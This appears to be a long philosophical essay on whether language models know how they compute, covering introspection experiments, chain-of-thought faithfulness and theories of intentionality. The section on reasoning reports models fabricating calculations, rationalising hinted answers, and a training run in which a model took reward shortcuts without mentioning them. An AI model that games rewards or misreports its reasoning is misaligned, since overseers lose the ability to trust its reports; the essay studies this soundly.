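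Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose roughly that a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. They applied this definition to two examples from Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini had no way to read aloud, and they concluded that it was imitating how human writers talk about their work.

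In the other example, Comșa and Shanahan asked an older Gemini model whether its "temperature" was high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. When the setting was low, the model estimated that it was low, because its recent responses had been consistent and focused. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection, since the setting affected the text and the text affected the report.

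But anyone who read the same text could have drawn the same conclusion. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore also requires the causal link to run inside the model, not through text it has already written. The model must also register its state before describing it. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model's neurons to make it tend to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because the stimulation had made that word the most likely. Its answer would be true, but it would not have recognised anything about itself before saying the word.

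The stricter standard is better for methods. A pupil can tell from her written working that she carried, but so can her teacher. Haiku answered in one word, so it had no working to look over and could have known how it added only through an internal link.

### Predicting an answer and describing a method

Knowing what one will answer is different from knowing how one will arrive at it. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, make this distinction precise. A model's policy, π, is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible next word after a given text, *s*. Its parameters, θ, are the internal settings that produce those probabilities. If *f* stands for whatever one wants to know, the two kinds of introspection are working out:

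*f*(π, *s*), a fact about what the model will do

*f*(θ, π, *s*), a fact that may also concern how its internal parts do it

They call the first kind policy introspection and the second mechanistic introspection. A model needs only policy introspection to say what it would answer to 36 + 59, but it needs mechanistic introspection to say how it would reach that answer.

Their benchmark has 796 items and tests only policy introspection. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they couldn't produce a response and then read it. There were four tasks:

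- Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, in one's own response.
- Predict which of two actions one would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it.
- Pick out which of five similar questions led to a given response of one's own.
- Write ten indirect clues from which a fresh copy of oneself can guess a secret word.

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference that large would arise by chance about twice in a hundred tries (*p* = 0.021). GPT-5.2's predictions about the dilemmas also matched its considered choices more closely than its immediate answers did. The clue task revealed little because nearly every model scored above 90%.

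A model's ability to predict its own responses is real, but it doesn't require any knowledge of a method. Someone who wants to know what she would answer to 36 + 59 can just add the numbers. A model may do something similar by running part of the process that would have produced its response. Other models have different settings, so they can't run that process. A model should therefore predict itself better than other models can, even if it knows nothing about how it works. Naphade and colleagues describe mechanistic introspection as very limited even in large models, though they did not test it themselves.

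### Planted concepts

To test whether a model's report depends on an internal state, researchers can change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey did this with several Claude models. For each of 50 words, such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity when someone asked it to talk about the word, then subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference was a pattern that represented the word. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might plant a thought in it, and added the pattern to its activity while asking whether it detected one.

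Claude Opus 4.1, which did best along with Opus 4, detected and correctly named the planted concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a planted thought before it mentioned the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own text. When nothing had been planted, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials. The planted patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the detections.

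So Opus 4.1 failed four times out of five. In one trial with "ocean" planted, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had affected its wording, but the model didn't report it. Lindsey is also cautious about the successes, because the model often described what the planted thought was like, such as saying it stood out unnaturally, and the experiment can't show whether those details were true.

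Another of Lindsey's tests is closer to asking for an explanation. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's response where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activity just before that point, it tended to say it had meant to write the word. Its account evidently drew on its earlier internal state and not only on the text. The claim that it had meant to write the word was still false, because Lindsey had inserted it.

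*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigates how models with publicly available weights detect planted concepts. In Gemma3-27B, some features respond to a planted concept soon after it enters the network. They suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer no when asked whether it detects one. Largely separate parts of the network, in even later layers, identify the concept. A model can therefore detect a planted concept without being able to name it.

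Gemma acquired this ability only in the later training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Before that, it reported a planted thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In experiments on another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability came from training on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other, and not from training to imitate good answers.

Other training seems to hide part of the ability. When the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Gemma detected and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

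These experiments show that a model's report can depend on what is happening inside it, which Haiku's explanation of its sum gave little reason to expect. But reporting a method is different from reporting a concept, because the model would need some access to which of its states led to which others. The mechanism in Gemma works more like an anomaly detector, and nothing anomalous happens when Haiku adds 36 and 59. A comparable test for methods would change how a model adds, perhaps by switching off the path that computes the last digit, and check whether its explanation changed.

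### Teaching a model to explain itself

If a model gives false explanations because it learned them from people, one remedy is to train it on explanations that are true of the model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with three kinds of question, using experiments on the models to find the right answers:

- What does a given internal state respond to? If it is active for Tokyo, New York and Paris, the answer might be "city names".
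- What would happen if a state from one sentence replaced the corresponding state in another? For example, a state from "Rome is the capital of" might make a model complete "Paris is the capital of" with Italy.
- Would the model's answer to a multiple-choice question change if someone removed a hint, such as "Hint: B"?

For the last two, the researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer questions about the original, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same questions about Qwen. They counted an answer as correct only if it was right about both whether the output would change and what the output would be.

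| Question about Qwen3-8B | Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an internal state | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Untrained Qwen predicted that its answer would change without the hint in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had picked questions so that about half the answers would change. It was relying on hints but could rarely report this. Training largely fixed the problem.

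Li and colleagues take the gap between the first two columns as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. Their results on the first kind of question suggest a more modest interpretation. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for the accuracy of its descriptions of the original, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, scored 77.0 on the same task. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 74.1 at best. The researchers suggest that a model explains another well when their internal activity is similar. If so, the trained copy does well because it is built like the model it describes.

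Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing knowledge of a method. Researchers worked out how Haiku adds by making such replacements, and a model that could predict the result of every possible replacement would know a good deal about its method. But the trained copy of Qwen predicts one replacement at a time, in sentences about facts such as capitals. It hasn't learned to combine the results to describe a series of steps, such as "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately". The researchers also gave it the replacement state as part of the question, so it wasn't reporting on a process under way inside it.

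The training also needs correct answers, which have to come from experiments on the model. To teach Haiku to describe how it adds, researchers would first have to find out how it adds. But the trained models answered new questions of the kinds they had practised, so a model that had learned to describe several known methods might be able to describe one that nobody had studied.

### Reasoning written before the answer

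Haiku gave its explanation after answering. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and that text affects what they write next, so one might expect it to describe their method more accurately than an explanation given afterwards.

A trained model can sometimes describe its method accurately. Anthropic reports that when Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning matched its internal features, which included one for the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily work out, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

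Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, reports a similar problem with ordinary questions. When asked in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes both times, with a sensible-looking argument for each answer. Preliminary evidence suggests that the models had a bias towards yes or no and that their arguments merely justified it. The rate was as high as 13% for some models in public use, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, both of which reasoned at length before answering. Those low rates are encouraging, though the test detects such arguments only when the two answers contradict each other.

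Training can also make what a model writes differ from what it does. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a good score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) showing that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

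Words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the scorer no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The penalised run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released, but Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

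The penalty made the model less likely to write about its shortcuts, and the model could avoid the penalty while still using them, so it need not have decided to hide anything. In one way this is more troubling than Haiku's mistake. There is no evidence that Haiku's explanation was ever connected with the way it adds, but this model mentioned nearly nine out of ten of its shortcuts before the penalty weakened the connection. Later training can therefore make a fairly reliable account of a model's method less reliable.

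### People misdescribe their methods too

Comșa and Shanahan point out that many writers doubt whether people have direct access to their own minds. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe how they reach their judgements. When asked, they give a plausible explanation, much as they would for another person's behaviour. Even when the explanation is correct, it is a good guess rather than an observation of their own thinking.

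Riding a bicycle is a familiar example of a physical skill like this. Most cyclists would probably say they begin a left turn by turning the handlebars left. At normal speeds, they first turn them slightly right, which makes the bicycle lean left. They do this reliably for years while believing that they turn left first.

Haiku's explanation of its sum is much the same kind of mistake. Haiku gave the usual account of how people add, which was wrong in its case. Anyone who thinks this mistake shows that Haiku merely imitates understanding should explain why the cyclist's mistake doesn't show the same about her.

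People are probably much better at reporting calculations they do deliberately, one step at a time, than at reporting how they balance or recognise a face. Someone who says she carried the 1 usually did. Haiku adds small numbers in a single pass without writing anything down, which is more like recognising a face. A model that writes out its working is a fairer comparison with a person doing a sum on paper, but such models have a mixed record. Qwen3-32B often gave correct sums that didn't match the steps it had just written.

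### No method, or no knowledge of it?

The evidence that Haiku has a method for adding came from experiments on its circuits and doesn't depend on how Haiku explains its answers. Its false explanation therefore doesn't show that it has no method.

Haiku differs from Irina, the skater with a false idea of her own jump, though a defender of Bengson and Moffett might compare the two and deny that Haiku knows how to add. Irina acts on her false idea. Haiku told its story about carrying after it had done the sum, and the researchers found no sign that the story had any part in producing 95. So even if the story counts as a false belief, the model doesn't act on it when it adds. The story is more like the cyclist's belief about her handlebars, and most people would say that she knows how to ride.

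In other cases, a model that gives a false account may have no method at all. When Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, it apparently hadn't calculated anything. That claim is false in the same way as Haiku's claim to have carried, and a reader couldn't tell from the text alone that one model had a method and the other was guessing. Asking for more sums and cosines would help, because a model that is guessing should soon make mistakes.

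A false or missing account also does not always show that a model lacks the relevant information. Untrained Qwen rarely said that it depended on hints, but after a modest amount of training, a copy said so in most cases. Gemma's detection rate rose sharply once researchers removed a pattern associated with refusing. Both models may already have contained much of what they needed for a correct report, even though it had little effect on what they said.

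Even so, a model that gives a false account of its method is harder to correct. If Haiku answered 85 to 36 + 59, a teacher who believed its explanation would give it more practice at carrying, but the error would more likely be in its rough estimate of the total.

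## Does training give a machine's internal states a meaning of their own?

Engineers decided which voltages inside a pocket calculator stand for 5. Training produced the state inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that corresponds to a total ending in 5, without anyone choosing it, and researchers found it afterwards. If a calculator's states have meanings only because people assigned them, then Haiku's state either means nothing until someone interprets it or got its meaning in some other way. Several philosophers think that a state can get its meaning through learning.

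### Where borrowed meaning comes from

Searle illustrated the kinds of intentionality with thirst. A person who has drunk nothing all day wants water, and her wish is about water whatever anyone else thinks. The French sentence "J'ai soif" is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way. A gardener who says the lawn is thirsty is speaking figuratively. The wish has original intentionality (Searle says "intrinsic"), the sentence has derived intentionality, and the lawn has neither. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies the distinction to language models and adds that original intentionality involves a subject to whom something is present as meaningful, so a representational structure isn't enough.

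If a word gets its meaning from a speaker's thoughts, those thoughts must get their meaning from somewhere too. In 1990 Stevan Harnad raised this question about computers and called it the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese would go from symbols to more symbols and never reach a horse or a tree. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same problem for neural networks, whose internal states are vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of symbols.

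Harnad proposed connecting the symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this connects one internal state to another and doesn't explain why the sensory state is about anything outside the machine.

### Dretske's recipe

Dretske wanted to explain original intentionality as an engineer would, by saying how to build it from parts that lack it. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes an essay in which he compares this to writing a recipe for candy, which can't list candy as an ingredient. Likewise, a recipe for thought can't include other people's interpretations, because interpreting something already involves thought.

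Dretske's recipe, in the 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, starts with information. A compass needle indicates the direction of magnetic north whether or not anyone reads it. But the needle can be wrong only relative to our purposes. If a nearby magnet pulls it aside, it indicates the combined pull of the magnet and the earth, and we call it wrong only because we wanted to find north. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes Dretske's view that only a system that can get things wrong has anything close to meaning when it gets them right.

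Learning supplies what the compass lacks. Suppose a rat is in a box where pressing a bar delivers food when a light is on. Some state of its brain, C, occurs when the light is on, but at first C has nothing to do with pressing. Then:

1. C carries the information that the light is on.
2. When the rat happens to press the bar during C, it gets food, because the light is on.
3. Through these rewards, C comes to cause pressing, and it does so because of the information it carries.
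4. C now has the function of indicating that the light is on, and so represents this.

If a flash of sunlight later activates C while the light is off, the rat presses and gets nothing. C has failed to perform its function, so it misrepresents the light as being on, and this is an error even if nobody interprets C.

The theory also answers the doubt Dretske raised in 1985 about the police dog. The dog's brain state caused the wagging, but the state's meaning seemed to explain nothing. C triggers each press of the bar, but what C indicated during learning explains why C, rather than some other state, controls the pressing. Dretske called the event that sets off a behaviour its triggering cause, and whatever arranged the system to respond that way its structuring cause.

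Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that learning doesn't secure the possibility of error. Roughly, if C can occur only when the light is on, it can't occur in error later. If sunlight could always have caused it, then perhaps C only ever indicated "light or sunlight", and the later press is not an error. Dretske can answer that the curtains were closed during training, so C did indicate the light then. But then C's meaning depends on how we describe the training conditions. Godfrey-Smith (1992) also concludes in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske fails to join reliable correlation with function, though he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

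They are hard to join partly because a state can be useful without being reliable. An animal's alarm at predators may be useful even if most alarms are false, since missing one predator could be fatal.

### Millikan's functions

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory explains meaning in terms of function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Pumping is their function because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping, which is why hearts still exist. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. Something can even have a function it rarely performs, as sperm do, since their function is to fertilise eggs and nearly all of them fail.

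On this theory, what a state represents depends on the parts of the system that use it. Some bacteria that are poisoned by oxygen contain tiny magnets, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field so that they swim down into water with little oxygen. Millikan says the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-free water, because the swimming helped earlier bacteria only when it took them there. On her view the magnets don't represent magnetic north, even though they reliably point to it. If someone holds a bar magnet over the water and the bacteria swim up and die, their internal magnets have misrepresented where the safe water is, even though they lined up with the field.

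*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that such theories assume a system already organised to use its states and don't explain how that organisation arose. That seems a fair complaint about an account of how representation began, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that states have meanings once a system uses them.

### A total ending in 5

To apply these theories to Haiku's last-digit state, one has to look at how training changes a network. The basic rule is:

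new settings = old settings − η∇*L*

*L* measures the network's error on some examples, ∇*L* is how steeply that error would rise with a small increase in each setting, and η is a small number that keeps the steps short. Suppose that early in training some state occurs, by chance, slightly more often when a total ends in 5. Strengthening its influence on answers ending in 5 would reduce the error, so the rule does this. The rule also adjusts the earlier connections that produce the state, which makes it a more reliable sign of those totals. Eventually the state controls the last digit of the answer because it occurs with totals ending in 5. Something similar happens to the rat, with food in place of a lower error. If the state for totals ending in 4 then occurs when Haiku reads 36 + 59, it misrepresents the total, which is 95.

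Millikan's theory requires a history of selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes this kind of training as cumulative selection, and considers the objection that its variation isn't random because the slope of the error directs each change. The objection seems minor, since a function depends on why something persisted, not how it first arose. A bigger difference is that training changes one network, whereas natural selection works on a population in which some members leave more offspring. But learning also changes a single animal, and Millikan allows learning to create functions.

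Training history helps to distinguish Kripke's faulty adder from the identical cipher machine. If one network learned from sums and the other from ciphers, an output of 85 is a mistake for the first and correct for the second. This doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic, though, because the sums in training would fit some version of quus just as well, meaning a function that matches addition on those sums but differs from it on others.

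Exactly what the state represents is also uncertain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) takes a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about brains and applies it to trained models. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when she sees a horse in bad light. Something must make the state mean "dog" rather than "dog, or horse in bad light". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a cruder version in which the other cause is a blow to the head.

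In Haiku's case, the state might mean that the total ends in 5, or only that the next number in the text ends in 5. The difference matters if a training text contained a mistake such as 36 + 59 = 94. The state would be correct if its job is to track the total, but wrong if its job is to predict the text. Most printed sums are correct, so training favoured a state that did both. Haiku uses the same feature to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 in very different texts, which is some reason to prefer the total, because those texts have addition in common. The two answers may be compatible, since a state can help to predict text by tracking totals, much as a heart keeps an animal alive by pumping blood.

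Egan distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content. On one theory of movement, the brain works out how to reach a target by subtracting the position of the hand from the position of the target. A sailor who knows where his ship and some buried treasure lie in relation to his home port could set a course with the same subtraction. The mathematics doesn't change with the surroundings. These examples suggest that the last-digit state may stand only for a digit, while other parts of Haiku determine whether the digit belongs to a minute or a year.

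Other states may stand for things people have no word for. In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's training could give it partly "alien" contents. The Llama neuron that promoted 948 and 891 along with 5 could be an example, or it could just be a rough detector that makes mistakes. It is hard to tell which without knowing the neuron's function.

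*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a mapping between a model's states and the world doesn't by itself establish that the model represents the world. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that chance correlations multiply as models grow, and recommend finding out which parts of a network use a state and how it contributes to success and failure. Lindsey and colleagues did some of this by swapping features in Haiku, but they studied the finished model, so their experiments don't show why the last-digit state gained its influence. Researchers could investigate that by saving copies of a network during training and testing each one. Biologists can rarely do the same with an organism's ancestors, because most of them are gone.

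### People chose the goal

Haiku learned to add because people wanted a model that predicted text well. A reader of the blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann, commented that meaning therefore still comes from outside, from the people who write the training text, set the targets and interpret the outputs. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, compared a language model to a PID controller, a simple regulator that can hold an oven at a steady temperature. Engineers also tune a controller until it works, and they judge whether it has succeeded.

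But choosing a goal for training doesn't assign a meaning to the states that result. The people who trained Haiku didn't have a last-digit state in mind. Similarly, an experimenter decides when a rat gets food, and police officers decide what a sniffer dog should find, but they don't decide what any state of the animal's brain stands for. An engineer who tunes an oven controller by hand usually does know what its states stand for, because she or another engineer designed them that way. If an automatic process had shaped the controller's states and nobody knew what those states did, a supporter of Dretske should probably accept that the states had a modest meaning of their own. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this too, since they think quite simple systems can have meaningful states and don't claim that language models understand anything.

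The rat wants the food, and this difference from Haiku is harder to dismiss. Dretske wrote in 1986 that symbols carry information in the true sense only if they matter to the thing that manipulates them. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) makes a similar objection to theories that explain meaning by function. These theories became convincing by explaining animals like the frog, which goes hungry if its fly detector fires at shadows. Language models were selected for producing acceptable language, and Cojocariu thinks the theories lose their force when applied to them.

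A wrong total during training changed Haiku's settings, but as far as anyone knows, nothing went well or badly for Haiku as a result. Someone who follows Millikan can say that this doesn't matter, because a function requires only that a state's effects explain why it persisted, and bacteria presumably don't want anything either. But bacteria can die, and a language model has nothing so obviously at stake.

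### Learning from text alone

In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Unlike the castaways, it has never encountered a coconut, and its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

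Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the people who wrote the training text lived in a world with coconuts, so the patterns in the text carry information about coconuts. Most of us have never come across enriched uranium either. We know about it from other people, but our words still refer to it.

That comparison shows that some thoughts can rest entirely on testimony, but not that all of them can. Someone who reads about uranium has already handled metal and seen rocks. Cojocariu stresses that a child has met plenty of cats before she learns the word "cat", and that the word then attaches to a connection she already has. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that a language model depends completely on other people's contact with the world, and that this is a substantial difference from the biological case.

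Coelho Mollo and Millière also need to show that training favoured states for tracking the world and not just text. Their main argument is about the later stage of training, in which people mark some answers as better than others. If raters prefer true answers, then states that help to produce true answers persist because of what they track. Cojocariu objects that the model's connection with the world is borrowed from the raters. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise maintains that the model learns patterns in what people say about the world, and that people supply the meaning. Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly marginal procedure should determine whether a model has intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and impressive performance are separate matters, so the procedure that supplies the meaning needn't be the one that supplies most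 of the ability.

More tentatively, they argue that in some areas, learning to predict text may be enough to give a network's internal states a meaning. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. It never received a picture of the board, but it developed internal states for whether each square was empty, its own or its opponent's. When researchers changed one of these states from "opponent's" to "own", the network predicted moves that suited the altered board.

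The numerals in a sum, like the moves in a game of Othello, can appear in the text itself, whereas coconuts can only be described there. The text also contains most of what makes 95 the right answer. Learning from text alone is therefore less of a handicap for the last-digit state than for a state that is supposed to be about fruit. But the text only describes people using numbers to fetch chairs or share out food, and Wittgenstein thought such uses gave mathematical signs their meaning.

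Giving a model a body wouldn't necessarily add to what its internal states mean. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions, and a separate controller carries them out. The language model doesn't learn from whether the actions succeed, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states mean. Training that adjusted the model according to whether the robot picked up a cup, for example, would add to what they mean.

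### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a man. If meaning depends on history, this "Swampman" has no thoughts about anything, although he walks and talks just as the man does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a "Swamp LLM", a network whose random starting values happen to be exactly those of a trained model. It would answer 36 + 59 with 95, by the same steps as the trained model. They accept that its states would represent nothing, because no history makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that Swampman's states would begin to acquire content once he learned from the results of his actions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a little further training could do the same for the network.

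Ordinary copies don't raise this problem. When someone downloads Llama, the copy has its settings because the original's settings worked, so it can inherit the original's functions much as a new heart does.

In another of their cases, two networks end up with identical settings, but one went through both stages of training, while the other only learned to predict text and reached the same settings by luck. On their view, some states mean something in the first network and nothing in the second. This is hard to accept, because the two networks would behave identically and every swap experiment would give the same result in both. Dretske could reply that history is meant to explain why a system has a state that does what it does, not what the state does now, and that for the second network the only explanation is luck.

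The reply is consistent, but it limits how much history can help answer the question of methods. A chance duplicate of Haiku would go through the same steps as Haiku, so it is natural to say that the duplicate uses the same method. But nothing in the duplicate's past would make 85 a mistake.

### Searle on training

Searle didn't think training would give a machine's states a meaning of their own. The man in the Chinese Room could run a trained network by hand. He could even train it, adjusting its numbers after each example, without ever finding out what the numbers stood for. Dretske agrees that handling symbols by shape isn't enough for meaning, and says a history is also needed. But that history belongs to the network, not the man, so his ignorance doesn't show that the network's states mean nothing.

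Searle's better objection is that there are no functions in nature. Hearts cause blood to circulate, but he thought we call this their function only because we value survival. If so, Dretske and Millikan rely on human interpretation without acknowledging it. Millikan's definition seems to avoid this, because earlier hearts persisted through pumping, and that causal fact would hold even if everyone preferred death. Searle could still deny that such a fact makes anything correct or incorrect, since a stone can last because it is hard and nobody thinks a soft stone is making an error.

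Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a conclusion like Searle's by considering speakers' intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Most people would judge that she said something false, even if everyone around her took her to mean the cricket bat. What she meant therefore determines what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no such intentions, so nothing determines what its sentences mean. They extend this to unambiguous words, on the grounds that marks and sounds have no meaning until speakers give them one.

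This argument works well against a system with nothing inside it to distinguish the two meanings of "bat". But if a model wrote "bat" because of a state that training had given the function of tracking the animal, that state would settle which meaning the word had, even if it fell short of an intention. The argument therefore depends partly on whether Dretske and Millikan are right about internal states, so it can't be used to show that they are wrong.

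### Dennett on people and their genes

Dennett thinks the meanings of people's mental states are borrowed, like those of his coin tester's states. In the essay about the tester, he imagines someone who has herself frozen in a capsule because she wants to live in the twenty-fifth century. To protect the capsule, she builds a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans when things change. Its goals might drift far from the ones she intended. Searle would say that the robot's states still have only derived intentionality, because she made it to serve her purposes. But according to Richard Dawkins, people are survival machines too, which natural selection built to preserve genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived for that reason, ours is too.

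Dennett concludes that nothing has original intentionality. He also denies that history always gives a state one exact meaning. A frog will snap at a pellet as readily as at a fly, and Dennett sees no deeper fact about whether its detector means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". There may also be no deeper fact about whether Haiku's state is about the total or the next number in the text.

His argument shows that having a designer doesn't by itself prevent a machine from having original intentionality. It is less clear that the argument shows people lack it. Natural selection has no thoughts, so we can't get meaning from it the way a French sentence gets its meaning from French speakers. Dretske could say that a process with no meaning of its own produced states that have meaning, which is what his recipe was for.

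*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality, for brains and machines alike, but it treats a system's history, including its training, as a separate matter. It identifies intentionality with having a finite structure that generates correct outputs over some domain, and counts current language models as having intentionality. Leaving history out avoids the trouble with duplicates. But a pocket calculator also seems to have a finite structure that generates correct sums, so the definition gives no reason to think that Haiku's states differ from the calculator's.

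### History and surroundings

In *Robots and Rule-following*, Diane Proudfoot contrasts Turing, who judged machines by their behaviour, with Wittgenstein, whose more demanding standard also considered their history and environment. She argues that by Wittgenstein's standard most, and perhaps all, future computers and robots won't use language, reason or have concepts. She takes this as an argument against the ambition to build an artificial thinker, but not against AI research in general.

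Dretske and Wittgenstein both appeal to history. Dretske requires only that a state have its own history of learning, while Wittgenstein, on Proudfoot's reading, requires the machine as a whole to have the right past and be in the right surroundings. Haiku learned that 6 and 9 make 15 by predicting text, whereas a child who learns this sum is also learning to share sweets, check her change and argue about whose turn it is.

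This leaves room for disagreement about newer systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention models that learn from whether a robot's actions succeed, and others that use tools and keep external memories. Such systems have more varied surroundings than Haiku did when it learned to add. On Raleigh's reading of Wittgenstein, which allows for machines, this could count in their favour. Proudfoot's "most, even all" suggests she would require much more.

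## What would it take for a machine to understand its method?

A child can know what every digit in 36 + 59 stands for without knowing why she carries the 1. So even if training gave Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal states a meaning of their own, Haiku might not understand how it adds. Understanding also requires connecting facts, not just knowing them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, you can know that it is raining just by looking, even if you know little else about rain. But to understand why your coffee spilled, you have to connect the spill with something else, such as your knee hitting the table.

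Most philosophers who write about understanding agree that it involves grasping connections but disagree about which ones matter. Queloz and Beckmann mention four kinds of account, and each could provide a different test of whether someone who adds by carrying understands the method.

### Four tests for a pupil who carries

On causal accounts, to understand something is to grasp what it depends on, and so to know what would happen if things were different. Causes are only one kind of dependence, since a carried 1 depends on the digits without being caused by them. A pupil who understands carrying in this sense can say, without first working out the new sums, that in 36 + 59, changing 36 to 46 keeps the carried 1, while changing 59 to 52 removes it.

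Alison Hills and others treat understanding as a set of abilities, including the ability to handle new cases. Suppose the pupil has to add 2 hours 36 minutes and 1 hour 59 minutes. The minutes come to 95. If she understands that a carried 1 stands for one whole unit of the next column, she will carry 60 of them as one hour and get 4 hours 35 minutes. If she has only learned to carry tens, she may write 3 hours 95 minutes.

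Others describe understanding as seeing how things fit together, an idea that Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, traces to the ancient Greeks. For example, borrowing in subtraction reverses carrying in addition. To work out 95 − 59, a pupil takes back the ten that she carried in 36 + 59. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 44, and if she sees no connection between addition and subtraction, she won't see that this conflicts with her having just added 36 to 59 and got 95.

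The remaining accounts treat understanding as bringing many cases under one rule. Carrying, for example, replaces a table of 10,000 sums with a hundred one-digit sums and a few instructions.

A pocket calculator does surprisingly well on these tests if we look only at its circuits and its answers. It carries when it should, its subtraction agrees with its addition, and it needs no table of 10,000 sums. It fails with hours and minutes, since it adds 2.36 and 1.59 to get 3.95 instead of 4.35. Most defenders of these accounts would reply that the calculator doesn't *grasp* the connections built into it. That may be right, but then the accounts depend mainly on what "grasp" means, and someone has to explain what grasping would be in a machine.

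### Features, connections and circuits

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) try to explain what machine understanding requires in terms of what researchers find inside networks. They distinguish three grades of understanding, each with its own kind of internal structure.

The lowest grade is conceptual understanding, which a model has when a single internal feature responds to many appearances of the same thing. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in pictures, and in descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. So the feature affected what the model wrote and was not just a by-product of its processing.

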